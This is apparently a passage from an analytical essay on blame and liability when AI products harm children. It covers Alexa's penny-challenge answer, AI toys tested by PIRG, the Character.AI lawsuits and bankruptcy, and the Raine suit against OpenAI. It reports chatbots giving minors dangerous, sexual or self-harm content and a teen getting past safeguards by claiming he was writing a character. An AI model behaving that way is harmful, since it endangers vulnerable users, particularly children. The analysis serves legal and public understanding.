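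Livdahl tweeted that she was "right there" and yelled "No, Alexa, no!", according to 92.9 NiN's *Amazon Alexa Apparently Suggested That a Family Take Part*. Her daughter said she was too smart to try Alexa's suggestion anyway.

Alexa's answer came from an article meant to stop children from doing the stunt. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* traced the answer to a page on a local news site whose headline began "Watch Out, Parents". Alexa read out the description of the stunt but left out the writer's later instruction never to attempt it.

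Amazon called the answer an "error" and said it had acted swiftly to fix it. The fix seems to have taken about two days. Livdahl posted her screenshot on a Sunday, and that Tuesday a TechRadar reporter asked Alexa for challenges in several ways and got no dangerous suggestions (*Alexa told a child to try a dangerous stunt*). When 9to5Mac tried, Alexa suggested a Fortnite game and defined the word "challenge".

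News coverage blamed different parties. TechRadar's headline said Alexa had given the advice "because that's what the search engine said", while Mediaite's *Amazon Hastily Reprograms Alexa After Device Tries to Electrocute 10-Year-Old Girl* blamed the device. PhoneArena's *Kids and the potentially lethal Penny challenge* criticized the news site for copying other people's stories and hiding who ran it. The site's page did warn readers, and Alexa left the warning out, so that criticism may be fair but has little to do with this incident.

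The technology site Input argued that Amazon couldn't have foreseen that Alexa would choose this search result. That is probably true, but liability for negligence usually depends on whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm. Amazon sold a speaker that read unchecked web pages aloud to whoever asked, including children, at a time when dangerous online challenges were well known. In court, Amazon could also have invoked Section 230 because someone else wrote the words, though the family could have replied that Amazon's software removed the warning.

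Readers also argued about the mother. In the comments on AppleInsider's *Alexa tells 10-year-old girl to touch live electrical socket with penny*, one person called her a bad parent. That comment got no likes, while eleven people liked a reply pointing out that she had been next to her daughter, stopped Alexa at once, explained the danger and told Amazon. Nearly half of the first 20 comments were about the design of electrical plugs.

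Some critics blamed her for having the device at all. The first commenter under Slashdot's *Amazon's Alexa Tells 10-year-old Girl To Put Penny in Plug Socket* wrote that people who put such things in their homes deserve whatever happens. One person replied by accusing companies like Amazon of wanting a society where "dead children were blamed on their parents trusting a company". Another commenter described a father with poor sight and limited mobility for whom Alexa had been life-changing.

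In *The challenge is simple* (2021), a thread on the discussion site MetaFilter, one commenter made the best argument against Amazon. The commenter said that a child who asks for a challenge has no reason to think she is searching the web, and that Alexa should have picked from a checked list. This was a reply to another commenter's suggestion that parents shouldn't let children put questions to a "stupid algorithm". A short list of safe games would have cost little to make, and a plaintiff could have offered it as a safer alternative design.

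### Kumma and the company behind its model

Kumma is a $99 bear from FoloToy, a Singapore-based company. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Moneywise. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of Kumma and three other AI toys for the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group. The fund released the results on November 13, 2025.

Kumma told testers where to find knives, pills and matches, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *When an AI Teddy Bear Crosses the Line*. Combs (2025) reported that it also explained how to light a match and discussed sexual topics in conversations lasting more than 10 minutes. PIRG, quoted by FlowingData (2025), described one toy that introduced sexual ideas its testers hadn't brought up. This weakens any defense that the user steered the conversation to sex.

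OpenAI blamed the toy maker, saying it had suspended FoloToy for violating OpenAI's policies. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* dates the suspension to the day after PIRG's report. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), published on November 20, says it happened "earlier this week", which would put it a few days later. OpenAI did not disclose the terms.

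FoloToy stopped selling all its AI toys, according to a November 25 email from the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, and changed the bear after an internal safety audit. Kumma was back on sale by December 11, when PIRG published a follow-up, so the pause lasted four weeks at most. PIRG found that the bear no longer explained matches or sexual kinks.

PIRG then examined the companies that supply the models. In March 2026 it reported finding more than 20 toys that ran on ChatGPT, although OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13. Its researchers built a teddy bear chatbot in 15 minutes, and the major AI companies asked toy developers for little more than an email address and a credit card, according to da Costa's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. In an email reposted as *AI chatbots aren't for kids* (Park, 2026), PIRG's president wrote that AI companies shouldn't be able to "outsource"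 child safety to toy makers.

Both companies deserve some of the blame. FoloToy knew it was selling a toy and could have run PIRG's tests before putting the bear on sale. In November 2025, OpenAI could say it hadn't known what the bear was telling people. That excuse is much weaker now that PIRG has publicly identified a group of toys using OpenAI's models. By Sharkey's reasoning about asbestos, a supplier that knows how others use its product may have a duty of its own.

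### The toys that failed again

When PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report, Kumma cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Two other toys did badly, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The GoLabs AI Panda listed 10 places to look for knives. The Alilo Smart AI Bunny, marketed for children as young as 3, gave sexually explicit answers for the second year in a row. Its maker had said in December 2025 that it was carrying out a "rigorous and detailed review". Both toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

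Parental settings didn't always help. A robotic pet made by Ropet photographed a researcher while its Minor Mode, which is supposed to prevent this, was on.

On November 23, 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys. They had found over 50 on Amazon's American site. Many listings promoted a toy for children as young as 3 but gave its age setting as 16 to 18. If a toddler came to harm, the maker could use the age setting to argue that the toy was misused, and the family could cite the advertising in response.

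Amazon first replied that it required sellers to obey the law. By December 2 it had removed most AI toys aimed at children, according to the advocacy group Fairplay. Amazon now says brands need approval before selling them. *Major retailers pull AI toys for children amid concerns* (Wingfield, 2026) reports that Walmart and Macy's have also stopped selling new ones. *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) reports, citing Fairplay, that eBay had not done the same.

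Amazon also removed toys that hadn't failed. Fairplay's list of removed brands includes Miko, whose robot PIRG had found improved and whose chatbot parents can switch off entirely. Temporary bans on selling many such toys will begin in California on January 1, 2027, and in New York on February 22.

Retailers had little part in the argument over Kumma in 2025, but a store that stops selling a toy can protect more families than a warning can, because parents don't have to know what model the toy uses or test it themselves. This doesn't protect families who already own the toy, which is why the groups also asked for warnings and refunds.

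### Children's recordings and parents' rights

In May 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle a federal case over children's voice recordings, according to the Justice Department's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. It was Amazon's largest penalty over Alexa and children, but the case did not involve dangerous advice. The government relied mainly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), which gives parents rights over data that online services collect from children under 13.

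According to Constantine Cannon (2023), the government alleged that Amazon had kept children's recordings indefinitely by default since at least May 2018, and that it told users they could delete recordings but did not always honor their requests. Amazon replied that it required parental consent for its children's service and let parents decide how long it kept recordings. The FTC, a consumer protection agency, brought the case with the Justice Department. It says the settlement required Amazon to delete inactive child accounts and barred it from improving its products with data that customers had asked it to delete.

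EPIC's *FTC Announces $25 Million Fine Against Amazon for Kids' Privacy Violations* (2023) noted that more than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles, so the $25 million penalty came to at most about $31 a profile. The money went to the government, not to families.

Parents were hard to blame here because Amazon had allegedly ignored their requests. But the case did little for children's physical safety. Even if Amazon had obtained every consent and deleted every recording on time, Alexa could still have suggested the stunt with the coin. The deletion right could even make it harder for a family to prove later what a device told their child. Livdahl's evidence was a screenshot of the exchange as recorded in the Alexa app.

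### Why the companies got most of the blame

In the Alexa and Kumma incidents, a parent was present or had bought the product, outsiders could easily check the fault, and the company fixed it quickly. Alilo's bunny and the recordings case help separate these features.

| Case | Parent's role | Who showed the fault | Time to a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa's answer | In the room | The mother, with a screenshot | About two days |
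| Kumma | Buyer | Testers with a bear | Four weeks at most |
| Alilo's bunny | Buyer | Testers, two years running | Not fixed after nearly a year |
| Alexa recordings | Entitled to have data deleted | Federal agencies | About four years after advocates complained |

Criticism of Livdahl's supervision found little support, largely because she was present, as a critic would want a parent to be. A similar incident in 2026 suggests how ordinary such supervision can be. A Texas mother was cooking dinner when, she says, Alexa interrupted her 4-year-old's story to ask what the girl was wearing, according to WBBJ's *Mom says Amazon Alexa device asked 4-year-old girl what she was wearing* (2026). NDTV reported that Amazon blamed a misfiring feature and denied that any person was involved.

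Parents are less protected from blame when they bought the product themselves. The Slashdot comment shows how critics can shift from faulting a parent's supervision to faulting the purchase, as childless respondents did in the Moxie study. News coverage such as CBS News' *Some AI toys may not be safe for kids* (2026) gives parents useful advice on what to know before buying. But after two years of such advice, a parent who buys an AI toy may seem more careless than one who bought Kumma in 2025.

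Being able to check the fault easily matters most for the toys. PIRG's testers needed only the bear and some time to find it, so FoloToy couldn't blame the bear's answers on a troubled child or an unhappy home, as Meta's lawyers did with K.G.M.'s illness. But a parent who tries a toy for five minutes may miss the fault if the toy's filters weaken only in longer conversations. Alexa's error was documented, but the reporters who tested Alexa after the fix couldn't get the answer again, and XDA Developers' *Amazon Alexa's web search results told a child to play* doesn't establish why Alexa selected that article.

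The speed of the fix seems to affect how long a company is blamed more than whether it is blamed. Amazon got most of the blame over the recordings, although the problem lasted for years. FoloToy's bear went from PIRG's worst example to one of its better ones, while Alilo's failed repair gave PIRG a stronger complaint than before. A quick fix shows that the company had control over the fault, which supports Voinea and colleagues' case for holding it responsible.

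The lack of an injury probably mattered more than any of these features. Amazon could admit an error with little legal risk because no family was suing. If Livdahl had been in another room and her daughter had tried the stunt, Alexa's answer would have been just as bad, but Amazon's lawyers would have had a reason to question the mother's supervision.

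## The lawsuits against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued that October. In *Testimony of Megan Garcia* (2025), her written statement to a US Senate subcommittee, she says she was the first person in the country to bring a wrongful death suit against an AI company over a child's suicide. The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* were the company that makes the app, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury could decide how to divide the blame.

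### What Garcia alleged

Garcia alleged that the company designed its characters to seem human and to keep teenagers talking. The characters remembered what her son told them, agreed with him and acted possessively, which she says drew him away from real people. The one he was closest to engaged in sexual roleplay and presented itself as his romantic partner and as a licensed psychotherapist. She told senators that when he wrote about suicide, it urged him to "come home" to it and never said that it wasn't human or that he should talk to someone who could help.

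She also alleged that the company falsely reassured parents by marketing the app as safe for children aged 12 and over. This bears on parental blame because a company that should have warned parents of a risk and didn't can hardly fault them for not knowing about it. But a family that claims failure to warn must also show that a warning would have made a difference, so the company could ask what the parents would have done if warned.

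Garcia says the platform had no way to protect her son or notify an adult. Her claim and the Techdirt essay's account of halted exchanges about suicide can both be true if the software reacted inside the chat but alerted nobody outside it. The dispute would then be about whether a company that can detect such a conversation must also alert a parent.

### Why she sued Google and the founders

Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on chatbots at Google. The families' lawyers say they developed the underlying technology there and left in 2021 after Google refused to release their chatbot, Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*. Both founders returned to Google in a 2024 deal worth $2.7 billion.

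The families took Google's refusal to release the earlier chatbot as a sign that it knew the dangers and then helped someone else take the risk. Google could reply that a careful company keeps a doubtful product off the market. That reply is a stronger defense of its decision in 2021 than of any support it later gave Character.AI.

As part of her case against the founders, Garcia quoted Shazeer saying in podcasts that he wanted to launch "as fast as we can" and that the product was meant to replace "your mom", not Google. The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them personally. In September 2025, the parties were still disputing whether it had power over Shazeer.

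Suing Google also protected Garcia in case the start-up couldn't pay a judgment, and Character Technologies later did file for bankruptcy.

### The May 2025 ruling

The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether the law would allow a claim based on them. On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed, though she dismissed Garcia's claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress.

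Conway distinguished the app's design, which she treated as a product, from its characters' ideas. Some claims are easy to classify this way. The lack of a real age check is a matter of design, and a character's gloomy opinions about life are ideas. A character that continues a romance after a boy mentions suicide is harder to classify, because the company designed the software to stay in character but the harm came through the words. A trial would probably have depended on conversations like that.

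The company's main defense was that the characters' replies were speech protected by the First Amendment and that its users had a right to receive them. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the replies were speech. Garcia told senators that the court had "so far rejected" the company's arguments. That rejection was provisional, because the company could have raised the defense again with more evidence.

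A free speech defense can bring parents into a case without blaming them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the US Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the industry's ratings already helped parents decide what their children could play. A chatbot company could similarly argue that families, not courts, should decide which characters a teenager talks to. That argument would be weaker for Character.AI if, as Garcia alleged, the app was rated as suitable for 12-year-olds, since parents would have relied on that rating.

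Conway also let the claims against Google proceed on two theories. The first was that Google effectively supplied a component, because it allegedly took a substantial part in building its models into the app. The second was that Google knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. The first theory is close to Sharkey's argument about developers whose models end up in other companies' apps.

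Conway's ruling showed other families that a design claim against a chatbot company could survive a motion to dismiss, which gave the companies more reason to settle. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and Conway didn't decide whether the app was defective, whether it caused Setzer's death, what Google knew, or whether anyone in his family was at fault.

### The Texas case

Two Texas families sued the same defendants on December 9, 2024. A mother known as A.F. sued on behalf of her 17-year-old son, J.F., who has autism, and A.R. sued on behalf of her 11-year-old daughter, B.R. Their complaint is attached to *Testimony of A.F.* (2025), which A.F. submitted to the same Senate hearing as Garcia.

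The best-known allegation is that a character told J.F. that killing his parents was a reasonable response to their limits on his screen time. The message was slightly less direct. The character wrote that it was sometimes not surprised by news of children killing their parents after years of abuse, and that it had no hope for J.F.'s parents. It was comparing ordinary house rules to abuse while talking to an angry teenager, though a defense lawyer could stress the difference between expressing sympathy and recommending murder.

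This allegation is awkward for people who blame parents. They usually recommend limiting screen time, which A.F. had done. If the complaint is right, the chatbot encouraged her son to see those limits as mistreatment, which would make them harder to enforce. The families also alleged that the app's design made it hard for A.F. and her husband to discover what was happening.

The families also argued in their complaint that the app's dangerous qualities "were unknown to everyone but Defendants", so a parent could not have been expected to guard against them. They said a safer design was feasible at little or no extra cost. That claim bears on who could have prevented the harm most cheaply, although the families' lawyers had an obvious interest in a low estimate. The families wanted the court to take the app offline until the company fixed it.

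The company had a more promising defense against B.R.'s claims because she was younger than the app's 12+ rating, so it could argue misuse. Her mother argued that the company had marketed the app as suitable for children under 13 and collected their data without a parent's consent, in breach of COPPA, the children's privacy law that Amazon was accused of violating. Many people would still ask why an 11-year-old had the app. That question is less damaging to A.F., whose son was well above the age rating.

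### How the two mothers answered blame in advance

Garcia and A.F., who appeared under the name Jane Doe, testified on September 16, 2025. Their written statements respond to most of the criticisms commenters had made of Setzer's parents, though neither was answering a defense lawyer.

| Possible criticism | Garcia's statement | A.F.'s statement |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody limited his use | Lists no limits | Screen-time limits, parental controls and no social media |
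| The app was obviously unsuitable | Marketed as safe for ages 12 and over | Rated 12+ in Apple's store |
| His parents should have noticed | The platform had no way to alert an adult | She saw a severe change, looked for the cause and took his phone |
| They should have read the chats | The company has withheld his last messages from her | She found and read them, after months of use |
| He was already unwell | "Gracious and obedient, easy to parent" | A happy, social teenager before he used the app |

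A.F. gives the fuller defense of her parenting. She says that when she took her son's phone to look for clues, he attacked her and bit her hand. Her account also shows a weakness in parental controls, since a working filter set to allow apps rated for 12-year-olds would have let Character.AI through.

Garcia could have said more about supervision, since she and her husband had confiscated their son's phone before he died, but she concentrated on the product and the law. Only one of her six requests to Congress concerned the role of parents themselves. She asked that companies not be able to keep a child's data from parents. She says she hasn't been allowed to see her son's final messages, although her lawyers have, because Character Technologies calls them trade secrets. Withholding the messages weakens any argument by the company that she should have read them while her son was alive.

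The last row of the table is the most open to dispute. Both mothers say that their sons were well before they used the app and declined afterwards. The order of events supports them, but depression and anxiety often begin in adolescence, and a trial would have tested their accounts against school and medical records. Chung and colleagues found that reporters seldom used medical records as their main evidence, so the public has mostly heard the families' account of the decline.

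### What the company said about parents

In public, Character.AI hardly mentioned the parents' conduct. It offered Setzer's family condolences and pointed to new safety features. When it decided to end open-ended chats for under-18s, it called its measures "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. Neither statement accepts fault or criticizes a family.

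In court, Character.AI relied on its terms of use as well as the First Amendment. A.F. told senators that the company forced her family into arbitration, a private process without a jury. The company argued that her son had agreed to its terms when he was 15, and that these capped its liability at $100. A.F. says that when the family began arbitration to challenge the contract, the company refused to take part.

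To enforce its terms, Character.AI had to treat a 15-year-old as able to accept them by himself. That position is hard to reconcile with blaming his parents, who had no obvious chance to refuse if he could sign up without them. American law generally lets minors cancel their contracts, though courts have sometimes enforced arbitration clauses against teenagers who used an online service.

A.F. also says the company made her son give a deposition, or sworn pretrial interview, while he was in a mental health institution and against the advice of the people treating him. A defendant can use a deposition to look for other causes of an injury, including trouble at home. Her statement doesn't include the questions the company's lawyers asked.

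It is unclear whether Character Technologies ever formally alleged that a parent was at fault. A motion to dismiss is the wrong place for that accusation, because the judge must assume that the family's account is true. A company would normally make it later, in its answer to the complaint, where a Florida defendant must plead comparative fault if it wants a jury to consider that defense. Lawyers often include the defense as a precaution, so even if the company did plead it, that would be weak evidence that it planned to focus on Garcia's parenting at trial.

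### The settlement

Google and Character Technologies agreed in principle to settle the cases in January 2026. The agreement covered suits in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to ABA Journal's *Google and chatbot maker settle lawsuit*. Nolan found no admission of liability in the court filings, and the parties did not disclose the terms. Lawyers for the families and Character.AI declined to comment.

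The public doesn't know how much the families received, how much of that Google paid, or whether the companies promised to change anything. A large payment from Google would suggest that it took the claims about its technology seriously.

Even if a settlement amount were published, it would be weak evidence of fault. Suppose a company expects to spend $3 million on a trial and sees a 30% chance of losing $20 million. Its expected cost is $9 million, so it would expect to save money by settling for anything less. A company with the same trial costs that was 90% sure of losing, but expected an award of only about $6.7 million, would also settle for up to $9 million. An outsider who saw a $9 million settlement couldn't tell whether the company had expected to win or lose. Either company might also pay extra to keep internal documents and chat logs out of a public trial.

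The settlement also doesn't show how a jury would have judged the parents. Garcia's claim arose after Florida adopted its 50% cutoff, so she risked recovering nothing if a jury found her more than half at fault. She may have settled because of that risk, the strain of a trial, a good offer or all of these. Because the case settled, no appeals court would review Conway's ruling, and whether chatbot replies count as speech remains unresolved.

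Judge Conway had set the trial for November 2026. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy that October, which would have automatically paused the case against it. Garcia might then have had to choose between waiting and going to trial against Google alone.

### The state attorneys general

Legal action against the company continued after the settlement. On January 8, 2026, Kentucky's attorney general sued Character Technologies and both founders. The *Complaint* does not name Google as a defendant. In May, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that had allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor.

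Arguing that parents were at fault helps a company much less in a case like Kentucky's, because no parent is seeking damages. A state that sues under consumer protection law seeks penalties or changes in the company's conduct for how it treated the public. How one family supervised its child has little bearing on whether the company misled thousands of others about its app's safety.

Other states had been investigating Character.AI since Garcia filed her lawsuit. On October 14, 2026, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the bankruptcy court. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes the notice at length. The states said they had tried and failed to agree on terms with the company, and that their investigations had found possible violations, including sexual and violent content shown to minors, weak age assurance and misleading claims about safety. As of that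 date, only Kentucky's attorney general had sued the company over these allegations.

The states listed nine conditions for any buyer:

- age assurance that doesn't rely only on a birth date the user types in
- restrictions on minors' open-ended chats
- removal of characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- safeguards for users in crisis
- a privacy program
- advertising opt-outs that work across devices
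- no use of chats to train models beyond what users and parents agreed to
- a chance for all users to delete their data before a sale
- an end to misleading claims about safety and about whether characters are human

All nine assign the work to the company and mention parents only as people whose consent it must respect. The states considered the company's existing restrictions on minors insufficient because they were voluntary and "could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser." This limits what lawsuits by individual families can achieve, because a settlement may persuade one owner to change a product, but the next owner may undo the change.

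### Why the company went bankrupt

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a company keep operating while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would shut the platform down if it found no suitable buyer.

Character.AI's finances suggest that lawsuits from grieving families did not bankrupt it. The monthly figures below come from a court declaration by its chief executive, Colin Adams. 404 Media reported them, and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats them. The 2026 costs are averages calculated from eight-month totals.

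| Item | Amount per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | About $7 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month ever | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

In 2026, the company spent more per month on computing alone than it had ever earned in a month. Even if it had matched its best month all year and had no legal costs, computing and staff costs would still have left it losing about $4 million a month. It was already spending $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, and Garcia didn't sue until October of that year. The Texas families made much the same point in a heading of their complaint, where they stated that the product was not "economically self-sustaining" and was never meant to be.

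The published figures do not list legal costs separately, but they suggest a ceiling. If August 2026 was a typical month for computing and salaries, revenue was no higher than the record, and the loss was $9 million, then all other costs came to at most about $5 million. That total would have covered marketing, rent and other expenses as well as lawyers and settlements, so legal costs could have been large without being the main problem. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Character.AI's filings, in which the company acknowledges that the business was unsustainable even without its legal problems.

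The lawsuits may have done more damage indirectly. Other AI companies have kept raising money despite their losses, but investors might hesitate to fund one facing an unknown number of claims over injured children. The company may also have lost users and advertising revenue by keeping teenagers out of open-ended chats. Adams wrote that many employees left because they doubted the company's long-term viability, though its financial losses alone could have caused those doubts.

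The threat of lawsuits may also explain why the company sold itself through a bankruptcy court. Its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says the company wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as far as the law allows. A buyer might otherwise worry about inheriting old injury claims. After such a sale, a family whose child was hurt beforehand would usually have to seek payment from what remains of the old company, or from someone else, such as Google.

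Even if Character.AI is found mostly at fault, the families may collect very little. The company had more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. The winning bids described below would bring in about $45 million in cash, some of which will go to the costs of the bankruptcy. People with injury claims normally have no collateral, so they are paid after lenders who do. The bankruptcy does not automatically protect the founders or Google. States can generally continue enforcement cases against a bankrupt company, although they can't collect penalties in the usual way.

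### The sale

Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, reports that the company's draft sale contract contained none of the states' nine conditions. On November 14, the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had existed for one day, as the opening bidder for the platform, at $10 million in cash. Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that the company asked the court to keep its financial backer's identity confidential. Faisal (2026), in *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction*, identifies the owner as Octave Fund I, a New York venture fund.

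By November 24, the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, and it formally opposed the sale. The company held private chats from more than 21 million American accounts, including 2.1 million whose users had registered as minors. The attorneys general argued that state law barred the company from selling these chats, and that no buyer could take over the platform without the safeguards state law requires for companion chatbots.

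Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI values at more than $32 million. The bid includes $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company owns. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on both deals for December 7 and 8, 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete them around December 31.

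In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says it will not transfer the accounts or data of under-18 users. The states had asked for children's chats to be left out of the sale, so their objection probably had some effect. The company also says the buyer will maintain its safety standards, but the announcement doesn't cover whether a court could enforce that promise.

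The exclusion covers only users the company knows to be minors. The states say that Character.AI had no adequate age checks from 2022 through 2025 and probably recorded many children as adults. The 14-year-old boy described at the start entered a false birth year, so if he had been using Character.AI, his conversations with the jealous girlfriend would probably go to the new owner. His mother could prevent that if she found out in time to have him delete the account before the sale closes.

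## The lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. OpenAI built the model and ran the service, so it had no supplier or app maker to blame. In its formal reply that November, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, that other people had failed to respond to his distress, and that ChatGPT did not cause his death.

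### What the Raines allege

According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the family, Adam was asking ChatGPT about geometry and chemistry in September 2024 and confiding in it about anxiety by late autumn. The Raines allege that it began giving him information about suicide methods in January 2025. By March he was using it for nearly four hours a day. When he wrote that he wanted to leave something out so that someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly asked him not to and offered their chat as "the first place where someone actually sees you."

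The design claim rests largely on OpenAI's written rules for how ChatGPT should behave, which the complaint quotes.

| In force from | Rule on suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| May 8, 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources, and don't "change or quit the conversation" |
| February 12, 2025 | Take extra care and try to prevent imminent harm, but still never quit the conversation; self-harm no longer appears on the list of disallowed content |

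The Raines argue that OpenAI dropped a clear refusal rule to keep people talking. They say a safer design was obviously feasible because ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text.

The 2022 rule may have been narrower than the ban on all discussion of suicide that the Raines describe. It covered a type of content, and a boy who writes that life feels meaningless hasn't asked for that content. A flat refusal could also leave a teenager in despair without advice. But the Raines don't need to show that the 2022 rule was the best one. All three versions prohibited helping a user harm himself, and the family quotes chats in which ChatGPT allegedly gave such help.

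The family blames poor testing for that failure. They allege that Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o, the model Adam used, to May 13, 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week. They say OpenAI's published results show that GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing requests for self-harm instructions when testers asked one question at a time, but 73.5% in longer conversations. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. It maintains that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release.

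In their failure-to-warn claim, the Raines explain why they didn't step in. They say that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as having built-in safeguards, that parents "had no visibility into their children's conversations", and that a proper warning would have let them prevent or monitor their son's use. They also cite a California law that, with some exceptions, requires a parent's involvement when a minor receives counseling. They argue that ChatGPT acted as a counselor without involving them.

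### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer to the complaint on November 25, 2025. The table groups its main arguments, as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, by target.

| OpenAI's argument | Target | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| He used ChatGPT for self-harm and got around its safeguards, both of which the terms of use forbid | The teenager | OpenAI foresaw this use, since it wrote a rule against it |
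| Users under 18 need a parent's consent | The teenager, and indirectly his parents | ChatGPT let minors sign up without it |
| ChatGPT directed him to help more than 100 times | The teenager, for not heeding it | The software detected the danger and kept talking |
| Others failed to respond to his "obvious signs of distress" | People around him, possibly his parents | OpenAI's systems received many of the same signs |
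| He had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT | Causation | A product can harm someone who is already vulnerable |
| Section 230 bars the claims | Nobody; it would protect OpenAI whoever was at fault | OpenAI's own model wrote the replies |

OpenAI described Adam's conduct as "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was so extraordinary that the company couldn't reasonably have foreseen it. That will be hard to show, because OpenAI had a rule against using ChatGPT for self-harm and later estimated that more than a million users a week discussed suicide with it. Less extraordinary misuse can still reduce an award by the user's share of the fault, so the realistic aim of this defense is to persuade a jury that Adam, who was 16, was partly at fault for his death.

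The argument about evading safeguards has a similar problem. His parents say he got past the warnings by giving harmless reasons for his questions, such as that he was inventing a character. That shows he knew he was getting around something, but it also suggests that a teenager's first excuse was enough to get past the safeguards.

The consent rule puts the Raines in an awkward position whether or not they agreed to their son's use of ChatGPT. If they did, OpenAI could say that they took on the job of supervising him. If they didn't, it could say that he was an unauthorized user. According to the Raines, OpenAI didn't check his age or ask for a parent's consent when he signed up. Without such checks, the rule does little to keep teenagers off the service and mainly helps the company after something has gone wrong.

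The 100 referrals are OpenAI's best evidence that it took some care. The Raines say the company's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, so ChatGPT may have offered help about once for every four flagged messages, though the two sides were counting different things. OpenAI also faulted Adam for his "failure to heed warnings". Mock jurors in the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues put most of the fault on a man who ignored an AI's warning, and OpenAI would presumably like real jurors to do the same. But the AI in that experiment gave safe advice, whereas the Raines allege that ChatGPT recommended a helpline in some messages and gave dangerous information in others.

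OpenAI said that a full reading of the chats shows Adam's death was "not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides point to his history of suicidal thoughts, and the family's own complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. They dispute whether ChatGPT made things substantially worse, which is all that California law requires the family to prove on causation. OpenAI's evidence about his history comes from what he typed, so ChatGPT had received it while he was still alive. The more clearly those messages show that he was at high risk, the more a jury will want to know why the conversations continued.

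To rely on Section 230, OpenAI would have to argue that ChatGPT's replies were in some sense other people's content, perhaps because the model drew on Adam's prompts and on text written by others. That argument fits poorly with the rest of OpenAI's answer, which takes credit for the referrals to help, because if those replies are OpenAI's own content, the harmful ones presumably are too.

### Whether OpenAI blamed the parents

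In the passages that news outlets have quoted, OpenAI never blames Matthew or Maria Raine by name. It comes closest when it cites the "failure of others" to respond, and when it says Adam told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people, including trusted ones, with "cries for help, which he said were ignored" (MLex, *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine*, 2025). He could have meant a friend, a sibling or a teacher, though many readers will think of his parents first.

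OpenAI can benefit from this argument without naming anyone yet. A California jury can assign fault to people who aren't defendants, and a company owes only its own percentage of damages for noneconomic losses such as grief. Suppose a jury set those damages at $10 million and assigned 50% of the fault to OpenAI, 20% to Adam and 30% to others. OpenAI would owe $5 million. If the jury instead found the others not at fault and assigned their 30% to OpenAI, the company would owe $8 million.

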